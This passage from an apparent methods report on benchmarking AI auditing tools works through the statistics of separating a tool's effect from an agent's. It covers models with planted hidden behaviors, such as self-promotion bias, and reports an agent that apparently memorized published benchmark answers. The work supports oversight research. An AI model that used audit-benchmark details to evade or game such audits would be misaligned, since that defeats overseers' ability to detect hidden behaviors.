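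An audit benchmark with three or four agents is far below that number. *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes the most common estimation method, which fits the tasks' parameters together with the distribution of test takers' abilities. Three agents provide almost no information about the shape of that distribution, so the estimated shape depends mostly on the assumption that it is a bell curve.

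*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 language models with up to 32 attempts per question, and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates. The study chose models from across the range of ability and gave each question only one parameter, its difficulty. Discrimination is harder to estimate because it depends on how success changes with ability, and repeated attempts by the same model don't add new ability levels. This favors the Rasch form for audits, at least until there are many more agents.

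Each target in AuditBench has 13 × 16 = 208 runs, enough for a fairly precise estimate of how hard it is for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the targets might rank differently in difficulty for another agent, and more runs with Haiku wouldn't separate T(k) from TA(k, a).

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes how researchers can use simulation to check whether their data are sufficient. They fit the model, use the estimates to generate artificial successes and failures, fit the model again to the artificial data, and compare the new estimates with the original ones. For a tool benchmark, the most useful comparison would be between the tool effects used to generate the data and those recovered from it. Close agreement shows that the design is large enough if the model is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model has left out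 an important interaction.

### More than one kind of ability

A single ability may not describe an auditor well. Multidimensional models give each test taker several abilities and let each question weight them differently. With two abilities, the formula in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) becomes

logit of success = weight 1 × ability 1 + weight 2 × ability 2 − difficulty.

Suppose the two abilities are thinking of hypotheses and reading feature lists, and that agent A has values of 2 and 0 on them while agent B has 1 and 2. In an audit by chat alone, with weights of 1 and 0, A is ahead by 1 logit. In an audit with a sparse autoencoder, with weights of 0.5 and 1, A gets 1 and B gets 2.5, so B is ahead by 1.5. A model with one ability would treat this reversal as tool–agent interaction. Adding the second ability would explain the reversal by B's greater skill at reading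 feature lists, and a separate test of that skill could then be used to predict how a third agent would do with the autoencoder.

Ríos-García and colleagues took this approach with their scientific agents. They used separate question sets to estimate each language model's knowledge and reasoning in every field, then predicted its success on full tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the choice of problem and its scope for 30.1%. Researchers could test auditors similarly by having them interpret tool outputs whose meaning is already known.

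The formula above assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognizing a person by either face or voice. Audits may not always work this way, because an agent that never thinks of the right hypothesis gains nothing from being good at testing hypotheses. Estimating several abilities also requires more agents than estimating one, so with only a few agents, testing the relevant skills separately is more practical than inferring them from audit results.

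### Tasks that no one or everyone solves

When every agent fails a task, the task's difficulty has no finite estimate, because a higher difficulty always fits the data better. On SWE-bench Verified, 27 of the 500 tasks went unsolved in every run that Bulut analyzed. The same problem occurs in reverse when every agent succeeds. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that both cases are more common when there are few test takers. Treating difficulties as random effects keeps the estimates finite by pulling extreme values toward the average, but the strength of that pull depends on the assumed distribution.

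When every agent fails with a tool, the tool's effect in logits is unknown and may not be zero. If a tool let the agent succeed 17% of the time, all 16 runs would still fail about 5% of the time. The tool might also provide a useful clue that isn't enough for success. Static evaluations are particularly helpful on such tasks because they can detect evidence that never leads to a correct answer.

Tasks with very high or very low success rates are also less informative. The information a run gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%, so measuring a tool's effect in logits with the same precision takes about five times as many runs at 5%. Even at 50%, comparing 16 runs with the tool and 16 without gives a standard error of about 0.7 logits on a single task, so a benchmark needs many tasks of medium difficulty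 to detect modest effects.

As agents improve, different tasks become informative. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only 164 could separate them. The tasks that no longer separated these ten had higher average discrimination across the whole leaderboard than those that still did (2.52 versus 1.82), because they distinguished the weak systems of 2023 from the strong ones of 2025. Similarly, a target model that works very well for comparing today's agents could be useless for measuring what a tool adds to a later agent that finds the behavior every time by chatting with the model.

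## When the data cannot tell tool from agent

A statistical model can separate a tool's contribution from an agent's only if the data include comparisons that distinguish them. Some audit data contain no such comparisons, and adding runs or tasks doesn't help.

### Two blocks with nothing in common

Suppose one laboratory tests agents A and B with tools K and L, and another tests agents C and D with tools M and N. All four agents attempt the same tasks, neither laboratory tests an agent without a tool, and there are so many runs that chance no longer matters. The average results, in logits, are:

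| | Tool K | Tool L | Tool M | Tool N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.0 | 0.6 | | |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 1.0 | | |
| Agent C | | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Agent D | | | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If each result is simply the agent's skill plus the tool's effect, both of these solutions fit perfectly:

| | A | B | C | D | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
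| Solution 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

In solution 1, the second laboratory has the better tools, and N is the best of the four. In solution 2, the second laboratory has the better agents, and L is the best tool. Solution 2 differs only in subtracting 1.0 from tools M and N and adding it to agents C and D. This leaves every sum in the grid unchanged, as would any other constant. The solutions' predictions differ only for pairs that nobody has tested. For example, agent A with tool N would succeed 80% of the time under solution 1 and 60% under solution 2.

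Data like these are *disconnected*. Comparisons within a block are still valid, since L beats K by 0.6 logits and N beats M by 0.4 in every solution, but comparisons between blocks require new data or a further assumption.

Exams with several judges have the same problem. Winsteps' *Subsets.txt*, from the manual for a program that fits many-facet Rasch models, gives an example in which separate pairs of judges rate separate groups of people. Betty gets the highest score, but we can't tell from the data whether she was the most able or had the most lenient judges. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that such *disconnected* data don't look suspicious in the output, because standard errors and fit measures are unaffected. The program therefore checks for separate blocks and prints a warning.

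The manual recommends catching the problem during data collection, when a small change, such as having some judges switch groups, can connect the blocks. After that, the analyst has to add an assumption, for example that the blocks have equally hard judges or tasks on average, or equally able people. In the grid above, assuming that the two laboratories' tools are equally good on average puts L ahead of N by 0.1 logits. Assuming instead that their agents are equally skilled puts N ahead by 0.7 logits. Random assignment of agents to laboratories would make the second assumption reasonable, but laboratories choose their own agents.

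AuditBench is connected because all its tools share one agent, but data combined from several studies may not be. AuditBench and the medical study by Wang and colleagues share no agent or target, so their results can't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5 is a better auditor than Gemma 4 31B or just had easier targets.

A random-effects model gives a single answer even for disconnected data, because it assumes that agents' skills come from one normal distribution and tools' effects from another, which makes some solutions more probable than others. In the grid, the second block's average is 0.8 logits higher than the first's. With equal numbers of agents and tools in each block, the model attributes a share V(T) / [V(T) + V(A)] of this gap to the tools. If V(A) is 0.6 and V(T) is 0.2, that share is a quarter, and the model puts N 0.1 logits ahead of L. If the two variances are equal, N leads by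 0.3 logits. If V(A) is more than seven times V(T), L leads.

Differences within the blocks provide some information about the two variances, so the answer isn't arbitrary. But it depends on the assumption that both laboratories drew their agents and tools from the same populations, which the data cannot confirm. The same kind of assumption largely determined the split between language models and scaffolds in the full SWE-bench data in *Model or Scaffold?*.

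### Workers who change firms

Labor economists have studied this problem for decades. A firm with high average wages may pay everyone well, or it may employ people who would earn well anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, modeled the pay of more than a million French workers at over 500,000 firms. In their model, the logarithm of a worker's pay is the sum of a worker effect, a firm effect, the effects of observed characteristics such as experience, and chance. Differences among workers mattered more than differences among firms and explained about 90% of the wage gaps between industries.

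*A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that economists can separate the effects of workers and firms on pay only by using data on workers who change firms. If workers who move from one firm to another typically earn 10% less afterward, the difference must come from the firms, provided that the moves are unrelated to chance changes in pay. If nobody moves directly between two firms, economists can compare each with a third firm that has exchanged workers with both.

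Economists find out which firms they can compare by starting with one worker and adding every firm that has employed that worker. They then add everyone who has worked at those firms, and repeat both steps until the set stops growing. The same procedure works for agents and tools. Starting from agent A in the grid, it adds tools K and L, then agent B, and stops without reaching the second block.

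Even connected data can be misleading if few workers change firms. The data determine the sum of a worker's effect and a firm's effect much more precisely than either effect alone, so an error that makes a firm's effect too high makes its workers' effects too low. If these errors have variance v and are unrelated to the true effects, the estimated variance of firm effects is too high by v. The estimated covariance between worker and firm effects, which shows whether high-wage workers tend to join high-paying firms, is too low by v.

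This *limited-mobility bias* can be large even in data on millions of people. Bonhomme and colleagues compare estimates for five countries before and after correcting for it. Firms' share of the variance in earnings ranged from 12 to 24% before the correction and from 5 to 17% after it. The covariance was negative in three countries before the correction and positive in all five afterward. An earlier study, *How Much Should We Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2020), also found the bias to be severe.

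A leaderboard on which most agents appear with only one tool could have the same bias. Estimating each tool's effect separately and then calculating the variance of the estimates would make the tools seem to differ more than they do. The analysis could also miss a tendency for the best tools to appear with the strongest agents. To check for these problems, one could remove some of the links at random and see whether the results change, as economists do with wage data.

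A single link between blocks can also mislead. Suppose agent A also tries tool M. Solution 1 predicts a result of 1.0 logits and solution 2 predicts 0, so the new result would decide between them. But if M adds 0.4 logits more for A than for other agents, M and N will both look 0.4 logits better than they are, and C and D 0.4 worse. More runs of A with M would make the result more precise but would not remove this error. Running all four agents without a tool would provide more links, but a tool's advantage with C and D might still not hold for A and B.

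Random-effects models avoid limited-mobility bias but can introduce a different one. Abowd and McKinney (2023), in *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research*, explain that these models give an estimate for every worker and firm, however poorly connected the data are. But the models pull every estimate toward the overall average. The version Abowd and McKinney tested also assumes that worker and firm effects are uncorrelated in the wider population.

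In simulations with 2,000 workers and 40 firms, Abowd and McKinney varied the true correlation between worker and firm effects. When it was 0.8 and the data covered six periods, the standard deviation of the estimated worker effects was 0.09 instead of the true 0.26, and that of the estimated firm effects was 0.43 instead of 0.25. Much of the difference between workers apparently ended up in the estimated firm effects. They recommend considering random effects when the correlation is below 0.4. The correlation in audit data could exceed 0.4 if laboratories with the strongest agents also build the best tools.

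Researchers who run audits have an advantage over labor economists because they can assign any agent to any tool. They lose this advantage when laboratories choose which results to submit. If a laboratory tries a competitor's tool with several agents and publishes only the best result, the pairing that links the two laboratories will make the tool look better than it is.

### Offering a tool and using it

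AuditBench offers the agent a tool and lets it decide whether to call it. The agent's instructions say not to spend turns on a tool "just because it exists". In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Uplift therefore measures the *effect of offering* a tool, not the *effect of using* it, which is the difference the tool makes in the runs where the agent calls it.

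Suppose that offering a tool raises success from 36% to 39%, and that the agent uses it in a third of runs. If the offer changes nothing in the other runs, the whole gain comes from that third, so using the tool must add 3 / (1/3) = 9 points there. This calculation requires three assumptions:

- Runs with and without the offer are otherwise alike. A benchmark can ensure this by using the same agent and targets for both.
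- The agent cannot use the tool unless the benchmark offers it.
- An offer that the agent ignores has no effect.

It might seem simpler to compare the runs that used the tool with those that didn't, but the agent may call the tool mainly when it is stuck. The results might then look like this:

| | Share of runs | Success without the offer | Success with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent would use the tool | 1/3 | 20% | 29% |
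| Runs in which it would not | 2/3 | 44% | 44% |
| All runs | | 36% | 39% |

Among runs in which the agent was offered the tool, those that used it succeeded 15 points less often than those that didn't, even though using it raised the success rate by 9 points. That 9-point gain applies only to runs in which the agent chose to use the tool. Forcing the agent to use it in every run might help more or less.

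Dividing an uplift by the share of runs that used the tool also magnifies the uncertainty. Chance differences between runs give an uplift in AuditBench a standard error of about 2.2 points. For a tool used in a third of runs, the standard error of the effect of using it is three times as large, about 6.6 points. Offering plain text completion lowered success by 0.5 to 1 point, which at that rate of use implies a loss of 1.5 to 3 points in the runs that used it. A true gain of 10 points would still be within two standard errors of that estimate, so the lack of uplift is weak evidence about the effect of using text completion.

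Failure to call the tool probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Scaffolded text completion reliably elicits some behaviors in document-trained targets, but Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents with the plain version found them in only about 15% of runs. If agents had used the tool in a third of those runs and it had nearly always worked, the rate would have been at least about 33%. Either agents called it even less often on these targets, or they used it poorly when they did.

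A distracting tool can violate the third assumption. The automated messages that keep an AuditBench run going tell the agent to review its available tools and their descriptions, so an extra tool may take up some attention even if the agent never calls it. Suppose this lowered success by 1.5 points in the two thirds of runs that didn't use the tool. That would reduce the overall uplift by 1 point, so using the tool would have to add 12 points, not 9, in the remaining third to produce an overall uplift of 3.

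Distraction that begins only after a call is part of the effect of using the tool. For example, agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target fewer questions. AuditBench's steering tools replace the ordinary chat function and return both a normal and a steered answer to every message, so agents have almost no choice and nearly every run uses them. The 13.2-point loss with honesty steering is therefore close to the effect of using it.

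Someone who plans to let an agent work alone with a tool needs to know the effect of offering it, while someone improving the technique will care more about the effect of using it. Differences in how often agents use a tool can also look like an interaction between tool and agent. If one agent calls the tool in a third of runs and another calls it in every run, a gain of 9 points per run in which it is used gives uplifts of 3 and 9 points, even though both agents use the tool equally well.

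### Language models inside tools

Half of AuditBench's 12 tools contain a language model other than the target, so their results depend partly on that model's skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the inputs for the three scaffolded tools and filters the sparse autoencoder's features. Petri uses Haiku to question the target and Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the conversations. The activation oracle is itself a language model.

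The autoencoder's filters show how much judgment this can involve. One has Haiku keep features about specific topics and about "concerning, surprising, or unexpected patterns". Another has it reject groups of features about AI systems, including a model's identity and capabilities. These rules remove a lot of noise but may also remove evidence. One of the hidden behaviors is a subtle bias toward self-promotion, and a target with this bias could well activate features about its own identity and capabilities. If the autoencoder fails on such a target, the filter may be the cause.

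For scaffolded text completion, counting the second model as part of the tool settles where the credit goes but not what produced the gain. The scaffolded version differs from the plain one in several ways:

- **The added model.** Haiku writes the inputs as a separate job, optionally following a hint from the agent.
- **Extra computation.** One call returns up to 100 results. The inputs reach the agent as tool output, which doesn't count toward its budget of 25,000 tokens. If the agent wrote 100 inputs of 50 tokens each, it would use a fifth of that budget.
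- **Expert advice.** The researchers' instructions to Haiku suggest openings that might work, such as internal memos, debug logs and sentences that break off at a sensitive point.

The gain might have little to do with text completion itself. To find out, researchers could have Haiku write up to 100 ordinary chat messages at once and give the agent the target's answers. None of AuditBench's 13 configurations does this:

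| | Ordinary chat | Text completion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes each input | 35.5% | about 35% |
| Haiku writes up to 100 inputs at once | not tested | 58.0% |

If scaffolded chat also scored about 58%, text completion would be unnecessary, and the gain would come from the added model, the computation and the advice. If it scored about 36%, the gain would require both text completion and the scaffolding. A score in between would mean scaffolding also helps with ordinary chat, but less.

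Scaffolding raised the scores of three different techniques by roughly 17 to 23 points, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from what the scaffolded tools have in common. But the technique clearly matters for some targets. Scaffolded user sampling exposed favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers because the target, writing as the user, claimed to work at Anthropic. Ordinary questions would be much less likely to produce that clue, even if Haiku wrote many more of them.

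Scaffolded chat would not separate the effect of the added model from that of the extra computation. To separate them, researchers could replace Haiku with a fixed list of 100 inputs, which would provide the same number of results without a model adapting the inputs to the investigation. They could also give the default agent a larger budget to see how much it gains from more computation alone.

The model inside a tool also complicates comparisons between agents. If AuditBench switched to a stronger agent and upgraded the inner model to match, each agent would have a different version of the tool, and readers couldn't tell whether better results came from better inputs or better investigation. If AuditBench kept Haiku inside the tool, every agent would have the same tool, but a stronger agent might gain little from it because the agent could write better inputs than Haiku. The smaller uplift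 would be a fair result for the tool with Haiku inside, but weak evidence about text completion with a better model writing the inputs.

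## Designing a benchmark that separates them

Radiology has an established way to separate a tool's contribution from its user's. How often doctors spot a disease on a scan depends on the imaging method, the doctor and the patient. In a *multi-reader multi-case study*, several doctors (the readers) interpret images of the same patients (the cases) taken with each method. In an interpretability benchmark, the agents correspond to the readers, the tasks to the cases, and the tools to the imaging methods.

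Some of these studies measure uplift directly. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* compares cardiologists' AUROC with and without help from an AI system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks suspicious areas on scans, and according to its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), makers of certain image analyzers must show that the software improves the performance of the people reading the images. Testing the software on its own is a separate assessment, similar to the static evaluations of interpretability tools.

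### How radiologists analyze the results

A reader's accuracy is usually measured as an AUROC, the chance that the reader rates a diseased case higher than a healthy one. An AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, so no single patient has one. The statistician Hillis explains that this rules out an ordinary mixed model with effects for readers and patients. Radiologists use two other methods instead.

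The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method gives each case a score by leaving it out. With n cases, the *pseudovalue* of a case is

n × (AUROC with all cases) − (n − 1) × (AUROC without this case).

If a reader's AUROC on 56 cases is 0.900 and falls to 0.895 when one case is removed, that case's pseudovalue is 56 × 0.900 − 55 × 0.895 ≈ 1.18. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, calculates pseudovalues this way for 56 cases. The analyst then divides the variance of the pseudovalues among methods, readers, cases and their interactions, as in the variance-component model.

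The Obuchowski–Rockette method keeps one AUROC per reader and method, and treats each as the sum of an overall average, a method effect, a reader effect, their interaction and an error. The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same patients. Cov1 is the covariance for one reader using two methods, Cov2 for two readers using one method, and Cov3 for two readers using different methods. With r readers, the difference between two methods' averages has variance

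(2/r) × [V(method–reader) + V(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)].

As r grows, this approaches 2(Cov2 − Cov3), the uncertainty that remains because one method may happen to suit these particular patients better. Only more patients can reduce it. If accuracy were a simple average over cases, the whole expression would equal twice the V(error) in the formula for ranking tools, with readers as agents and cases as tasks.

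*A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues, 2005) showed that the two methods give identical results if they use the same accuracy measure, covariance method and degrees of freedom.

An audit benchmark that reports success rates needs neither of the radiologists' methods. A success rate is a simple average, so the pseudovalue of each task is the result on that task, and the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz analysis reduces to ordinary variance-component analysis. The radiologists' methods become useful if agents rate how confident they are that a target hides something, and the benchmark calculates an AUROC from those ratings on targets with and without a hidden behavior.

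### How many readers and cases

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use existing data to plan a study. In those data, five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. The average AUROCs were 0.941 and 0.897, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from almost exactly zero to 0.088, so it included both negligible differences and ones that might matter to patients.

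They then calculated how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05:

| Readers | Cases needed, for conclusions about readers in general |
|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

If the conclusions apply only to the five readers in the study, 126 cases are enough instead of 213. A nested design, in which each scan type has its own readers, would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings, compared with 8 readers and 2,144 readings for the crossed design with almost the same number of cases.

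Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they would limit the conclusions to the readers in the study. Obuchowski (2000) found that even four are usually too few when readers vary a lot. AuditBench has 56 cases and one reader, so by this standard it can support conclusions only about that reader.

### How agents differ from radiologists

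Agents are easier to study than doctors, partly because they can repeat a case as often as the budget allows. Most radiology studies have one reading per reader, method and case. Hillis and Schartz note that without a second reading, researchers can only put an upper limit on how much a reader's own inconsistency contributes to the variation in results. An audit benchmark can measure that contribution directly by having each agent repeat cases.

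Second, agents start each run with no memory of the last one unless the scaffold saves notes between runs. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between two readings of the same case so that doctors forget it. Agents don't need this gap, but they can remember a benchmark from their training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorized the published answer to at least one of six research tasks. AuditBench's list of 14 behaviors is public, so future agents may know it before they start.

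Agents are harder to study in another respect. The FDA warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent the doctors who will use a device, and models from one developer may be even more alike because they share training data and methods. If the tool–agent effects of any two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, four such models average out these effects only as well as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 unrelated agents would.

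### A specification

The following design uses 896 runs per tool, the same number as AuditBench.

Researchers should first write down the claim they want the benchmark to support, because the design depends on it. An example is "Offering tool K to current agents from the main developers raises their success at finding behaviors planted by fine-tuning." This names the tool, the population of agents and the population of tasks. Researchers should also state the smallest uplift that would matter in practice.

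The benchmark uses eight agents, a small and a large model from each of four developers. Half of the agents use a simple scaffold and half a more elaborate one, so that the results aren't tied to one scaffold. The simple scaffold goes to two developers' small models and the other two developers' large models, so scaffold and size don't change together. Any language model inside a tool stays the same for every agent.

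The benchmark has 56 targets, as in AuditBench, but 28 behaviors instead of 14. Each behavior appears in two of the four training recipes, and the pairs rotate so that each recipe is used equally often. This design still shows how uplift depends on the recipe.

Benchmark designers should check that each target shows the behavior attributed to it, because a wrong answer key makes correct audits look like failures. Even published answers can be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* re-examined a component that earlier work had labeled as attending to the previous word fragment, and found that this fragment received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples.

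A benchmark can reasonably include many difficult targets, as long as researchers don't choose them by how well a particular tool works on them. The FDA gives similar advice about difficult scans. Researchers can use pilot runs without any tool to pick targets of medium difficulty, but they then need to collect new runs for the comparison. Otherwise, targets on which the pilot agent was merely unlucky will seem easier later. Developers should tune their tools on separate targets that don't count toward the score. The 12 targets that Sheshadri and colleagues used for tuning did count toward it.

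Every agent audits every target with every tool, twice. The second run makes it possible to separate chance from three-way interactions between agent, target and tool. Companies sometimes update the models they host, so the researchers should fix the versions where they can and run the conditions in random order over the same period. If all the runs without a tool came first, a later update to the agent could look like uplift from the tool.

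The researchers fix the grading rules before the first run. They give the grader only the agent's answer, without identifying the agent or the tool it used. People also grade a sample of answers from every condition to estimate the grader's error rates, which the researchers use to correct the results.

### Control arms

A control arm is a condition that differs from the tool condition in one respect. Five arms with invented success rates show what each can reveal:

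| Arm | What the agent gets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Chat with the target | 36% |
| Tool offered | Chat, and the tool if it wants it | 39% |
| Sham tool | The same tool, with output from the wrong model | 33% |
| Compulsory use | Chat, and an instruction it must use the tool | 43% |
| Equal computation | Chat, with as much computation as the tool arm uses | 38% |

Offering the agent the tool raises its score by 3 points. The agent scores 6 points higher with the real tool than with the sham, so the tool's information helps, but merely having such a tool lowers the agent's score by 3 points. Requiring the agent to use the tool adds another 4 points, so the agent calls it too rarely. Chat with the same amount of computation scores nearly as high as the optional tool.

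*Sham tools.* For tools that return a report, such as AuditBench's autoencoder, researchers can substitute a report on another model. If that model has its own hidden behavior, the report may lead the agent to pursue a real but irrelevant clue, which would exaggerate the harm from distraction. A model that went through the same kind of training on neutral data is a better choice, because its report would look similar but wouldn't point to any particular behavior. Steering needs a different sham, because the agent would notice if another model answered its questions. Researchers could steer the real target in a random direction with the same strength.

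The compulsory-use arm matters most for tools that agents neglect, such as plain text completion in AuditBench. The benchmark should define what counts as use, because an agent could otherwise make one careless call and carry on as before. For tools with a fixed report, the program can insert the report at the start of every run.

*Equal computation.* When radiologists read a scan once without software and then again with it, the second look alone might improve their accuracy. For software meant as a second reader, the FDA mentions a second doctor as a possible control. An audit could similarly pool two chat-only runs and let the agent choose ten guesses from both. The scaffolded chat described in the previous section is another such control.

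Extra computation doesn't necessarily help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared an agent that designed its own experiments with a model that read a fixed set of results once. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls for each component it explained but did no better overall.

A benchmark should include some targets without a hidden behavior, tell the agent that such targets exist, and accept "none" as an answer. An agent that knows every target has a hidden behavior has no reason to conclude that a target is harmless. The FDA describes a similar problem, which it calls context bias: readers of medical images may change how they read when they realize that a study contains unusually many diseased patients. If the benchmark includes targets without a hidden behavior, a tool that raises the success rate by making agents more suspicious would also raise the rate of false reports.

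A benchmark could give every tool a small sham arm and run a full-size one only for tools that seem to help. With 224 sham runs and 896 real ones per tool, the difference between the two arms would have a standard error of about 3.6 points from chance alone. That is too imprecise to detect a modest effect for one tool, but the average difference over 12 tools would have a standard error of about 1 point.

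### Anchors

If a benchmark changes its agents and tasks every year, readers can't tell whether higher scores come from better agents or easier tasks. *Anchors* are agents and tasks that stay the same from year to year.

Suppose an anchor agent scores −0.6 logits on this year's tasks without a tool. Two years later, the same agent scores −1.2 on a new set, so the new tasks are 0.6 logits harder. If a new agent scores 0.2 on the new set, it is 1.4 logits better than the anchor and would have scored about 0.8 on the old tasks. With only one anchor, this conclusion could be wrong, because the new tasks might be unusually hard for that agent. Using several anchors from different developers reduces this risk.

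Anchor agents should be models whose weights anyone can download, because companies withdraw hosted models. Their scaffolds, the grader, and at least one tool (including any language model inside it) must also stay the same. The nine benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* are comparable partly because one scaffold appears in eight of them and a second shared scaffold connects the ninth to the rest. The paper recommends anchors that distinguish well between models. Of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard does this best, and removing it increased the uncertainty of the combined analysis more than removing any other.

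Anchor tasks become less useful as developers learn about them. The FDA has the same concern about scans used to test software and discourages their reuse. It advises companies that reuse scans anyway to draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often each can appear, keep them away from the software's developers, and log who sees the results. It also advises them to report performance separately for new and reused scans.

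An audit benchmark could follow these rules by keeping its anchor targets private and replacing a quarter of them each year, so that consecutive years share three quarters of them. The anchor agents can't learn about old tasks, because their weights don't change. If new agents beat the anchors by 1.5 logits on old tasks but only 1.0 on new ones, the new agents have probably seen some of the old answers. The same comparison with a new tool would show whether its developers had tuned it to the old targets.

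### Spreading 896 runs

AuditBench uses its 896 runs per tool on a single agent. The same number could cover more agents with fewer runs each. The table gives the generalizability coefficient for ranking tools across agents in general, using the invented variance components from earlier. The last column assumes that targets with the same behavior respond to tools identically, so that only 14 of the 56 tasks are independent:

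| Agents | Runs per agent and target | 56 independent tasks | 14 independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Chance contributes the same amount in every row, 3.29/896 ≈ 0.004, because its contribution depends only on the total number of runs. The tool–agent variance falls from 0.15 with one agent to 0.009 with sixteen. If the effects are normally distributed, the design with one agent puts about 16 of the 66 pairs of tools in the wrong order, compared with about 10 for four agents and about 7 for sixteen.

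With 14 independent tasks, the tool–task variance contributes 0.60/14 ≈ 0.043, compared with 0.011 for 56 tasks, and adding agents doesn't reduce it. A benchmark with four agents and 56 independent tasks does slightly better than one with sixteen agents and 14 tasks. Once a benchmark has several agents, the next addition should probably be new behaviors.

Data from agent leaderboards also support drawing tasks from several benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,100, compared with over $47,000 for the full set.

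The benefit of extra agents depends on the tool–agent variance, V(TA), which no one has measured for audits. Hillis and Schartz suggest a way to judge whether an assumed value is plausible. The variance of the uplift across agents is twice V(TA), so the middle 95% of agents span a range of 3.92 × √(2 × V(TA)). With the invented value of 0.15, that is about 2.1 logits. A tool with an average uplift of 0.5 logits would have effects from about −0.6 to 1.6 across those agents, helping most and hurting some. If the range were only 1 logit, V(TA) would be about 0.03, and a single agent with 56 independent tasks would already give a coefficient of 0.79. But for a fixed number of runs, adding agents never lowers the coefficient.

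Using more agents can make the benchmark more expensive even if the total number of runs stays the same, because some agents cost more per run than others. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1–2 with Claude Opus, and Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper open model could do it for less than a tenth of that. Each additional agent also takes work to set up. With sixteen agents and one run each, the benchmark also can't separate three-way interactions from chance. Using eight agents with two runs each avoids this problem and loses little reliability.

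The specification above has eight agents in four pairs and 28 behaviors, each in a pair of targets. If tool–agent effects have a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same developer, and targets with the same behavior count as one task, the specification's coefficient is 0.79, compared with 0.48 for one agent and 14 behaviors.

Even so, estimates of individual uplifts would remain imprecise. When generalizing to new agents and behaviors, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 0.33 logits, so a tool would have to raise success from 36% to about 52% for its uplift to reach two standard errors. AuditBench's scaffolded tools have uplifts of roughly this size or larger, but its white-box tools have far smaller ones. A benchmark of this size could therefore identify the best tools but could not establish whether a typical white-box tool gives a small uplift.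 For only the agents and targets tested, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points.

### Incomplete designs

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by leaving out some pairings of agent and target. In a *split-plot* design, they divide the agents and the targets into groups, and each group of agents audits only its own targets, using every tool. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, show that such a design can match the statistical power of a fully crossed one with fewer readings, though it requires more cases.

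For example, suppose a benchmark splits eight unrelated agents and 56 independent tasks into two groups, each with four agents and 28 tasks, and each agent still runs every task in its group twice. This halves the number of runs to 448 per tool but lowers the coefficient only from 0.86 to 0.84. Splitting 112 tasks between the two groups would bring the number of runs back to 896 and raise the coefficient to 0.88, but building another 56 targets may cost more than the runs it saves.

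Both groups use every tool, so the tools can be ranked without comparing the groups. But the data can't show whether one group has better agents or easier targets. To keep the grid connected, one or two anchor agents should audit all the targets, or all the agents should audit a few anchor targets.

Another option is to give each agent only some of the tools. If each of four agents skips a different one of four tools, every pair of tools still has two agents in common. Researchers should plan the omissions in advance. If they skip a tool because it did badly with an agent in early runs, the remaining results will make it look too good.

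### Simulation before data collection

The formulas above assume balanced data, independent effects and success rates that aren't bounded at 0 and 100%. Researchers can test a more realistic design by simulating it. They choose variance components, then generate artificial successes and failures for every planned run and analyze them exactly as they will analyze the real data, repeating these last two steps a thousand times. The simulation should include related agents, related targets, grading errors and targets that no agent solves.

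The components can come from a pilot experiment or an informed guess. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating data* describes radiologists' procedure for both cases. A pilot with two agents would give only a very rough estimate of V(TA), so it makes sense to simulate several values. If the design works only with the most favorable value, it needs more agents.

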